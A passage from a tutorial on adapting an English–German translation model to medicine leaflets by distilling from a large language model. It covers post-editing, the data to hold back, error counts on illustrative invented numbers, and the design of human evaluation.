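| Human-made pairs only, 2016 | 38.2 | 32.2 | 4.49 | 4.59 | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Human-made pairs only, 2017 | 31.6 | 28.5 | 4.52 | 4.58 | 94.6% | 94.8% |
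| With back-translations, 2016 | 38.7 | 32.9 | 4.64 | 4.63 | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| With back-translations, 2017 | 32.6 | 29.2 | 4.65 | 4.68 | 95.4% | 96.4% |

BLEU fell by three to six points while human ratings stayed level or rose slightly. The fluency gains almost vanished for systems that had already learned from back-translations.

Post-editing can also correct words. One system translated "club", the weapon, as *Club*, an association, and the post-editor changed it to *Schlagstock*, a baton. Post-editing could even correct a systematic error. If a German leaflet has *Pen* and the round trip returns *Stift*, the post-editor is trained to change *Stift* to *Pen*, as the developer wants. This again requires original German leaflets.

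This post-editor is not given the English source, so it cannot detect that a translation left out "28 days". If round trips often drop such numbers, it will learn to add made-up ones. Developers working with medical text should therefore check every number after post-editing, or use an editor that is also given the source, as Li and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 to polish translations.

### A plan for one project

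Suppose a developer wants to adapt an English–German system to leaflets for injectable drugs, using a large language model as the teacher. The developer has 120 English leaflets, 40 leaflets first written in German, and enough money to have people translate 16 of the English ones. The following numbers are invented.

The first decision is what to keep out of training:

| Data held back | Purpose |
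|---|---|
| 12 English leaflets with human translations, about 1,200 sentences | final error counts and human judgments |
| 4 English leaflets with human translations | choosing filters and the length of training |
| 10 German leaflets | examples of natural German for the judges |
| 1,000 general sentences with human translations | checking what the student has forgotten |

The leaflets should be split by drug, because leaflets for the same drug repeat whole sentences. The translators should work without machine output, or their references will favor the systems that produced it. The teacher translates the other 104 English leaflets, and the remaining 30 German leaflets supply back-translations.

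Before any training, a pharmacist or medical translator should check the teacher's usual translation of every frequent term. This takes an afternoon or two and catches errors that filters miss. The developer can then filter out translations with missing numbers, the wrong language or repetition loops. If the developer uses a learned metric to choose among candidate translations, it should be one of several metrics, and the developer should not use it or a closely related metric to judge whether the project worked.

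The next step is to count errors in the held-back leaflets for three systems: the student before adaptation, the teacher and the adapted student. A trial run without the term check might give these results:

| Error | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stift* for an injection pen (240 cases) | 150 | 216 | 240 |
| Wrong word for "vial" (90 cases) | 50 | 36 | 3 |
| Missing or changed number (500 cases) | 12 | 4 | 5 |
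| **Total** | 212 | 256 | 248 |

The adapted student makes fewer errors in total than its teacher, but it now mistranslates every mention of a pen. The scattered errors with "vial" have almost disappeared. The numbers are safer than before, and the difference between 4 and 5 could easily be chance.

The developer can confirm that *Stift* came from the teacher by correcting that one word in the training pairs and retraining with nothing else changed. If the student then outputs *Pen*, the teacher's translations caused the error.

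Loops are too rare to count this way. At 20 per 100,000 translations, a sample of 1,200 sentences would probably contain none. But software can find loops without a reference translation, so the developer can search for them in translations of any available English text. If loops are common, briefly training the teacher further, as in Adaptive-SeqKD, may help.

Human judges should work in two groups. In one, bilingual experts see a whole section of the English leaflet with translations by the old student, the adapted student, the teacher and the human translator, unlabeled and in random order. They mark errors of meaning by comparing each translation with the English, not with the human translation, which may also have errors.

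The other group is German readers who see no English. They compare two translations of the same passage and choose the more natural one, or call it a tie. Their instructions should say that a grammatical sentence can still be unnatural. They also rate passages from the held-back German leaflets, mixed in without labels, to show how these readers score ordinary German leaflet prose.

The number of comparisons limits what the test can detect. With 400 that do not end in a tie, the standard error of the share preferring one system is

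$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 400} = 2.5\%,$$

so a split of 55 to 45 is two standard errors from even. Passages from the same leaflet resemble one another, and the same reader judges many of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The developer should set the rule for release before seeing any results. For leaflets, a sensible rule is that no dangerous error, such as a wrong dose or device, may become more frequent than before adaptation, however much the average improves. Among the versions that pass, the developer can choose the one the German readers prefer. A version that fails needs corrected training pairs and a new test. The new test needs different leaflets, because the developer has already seen the errors in the first 12. The developer should therefore hold back a few more leaflets than a single test requires.
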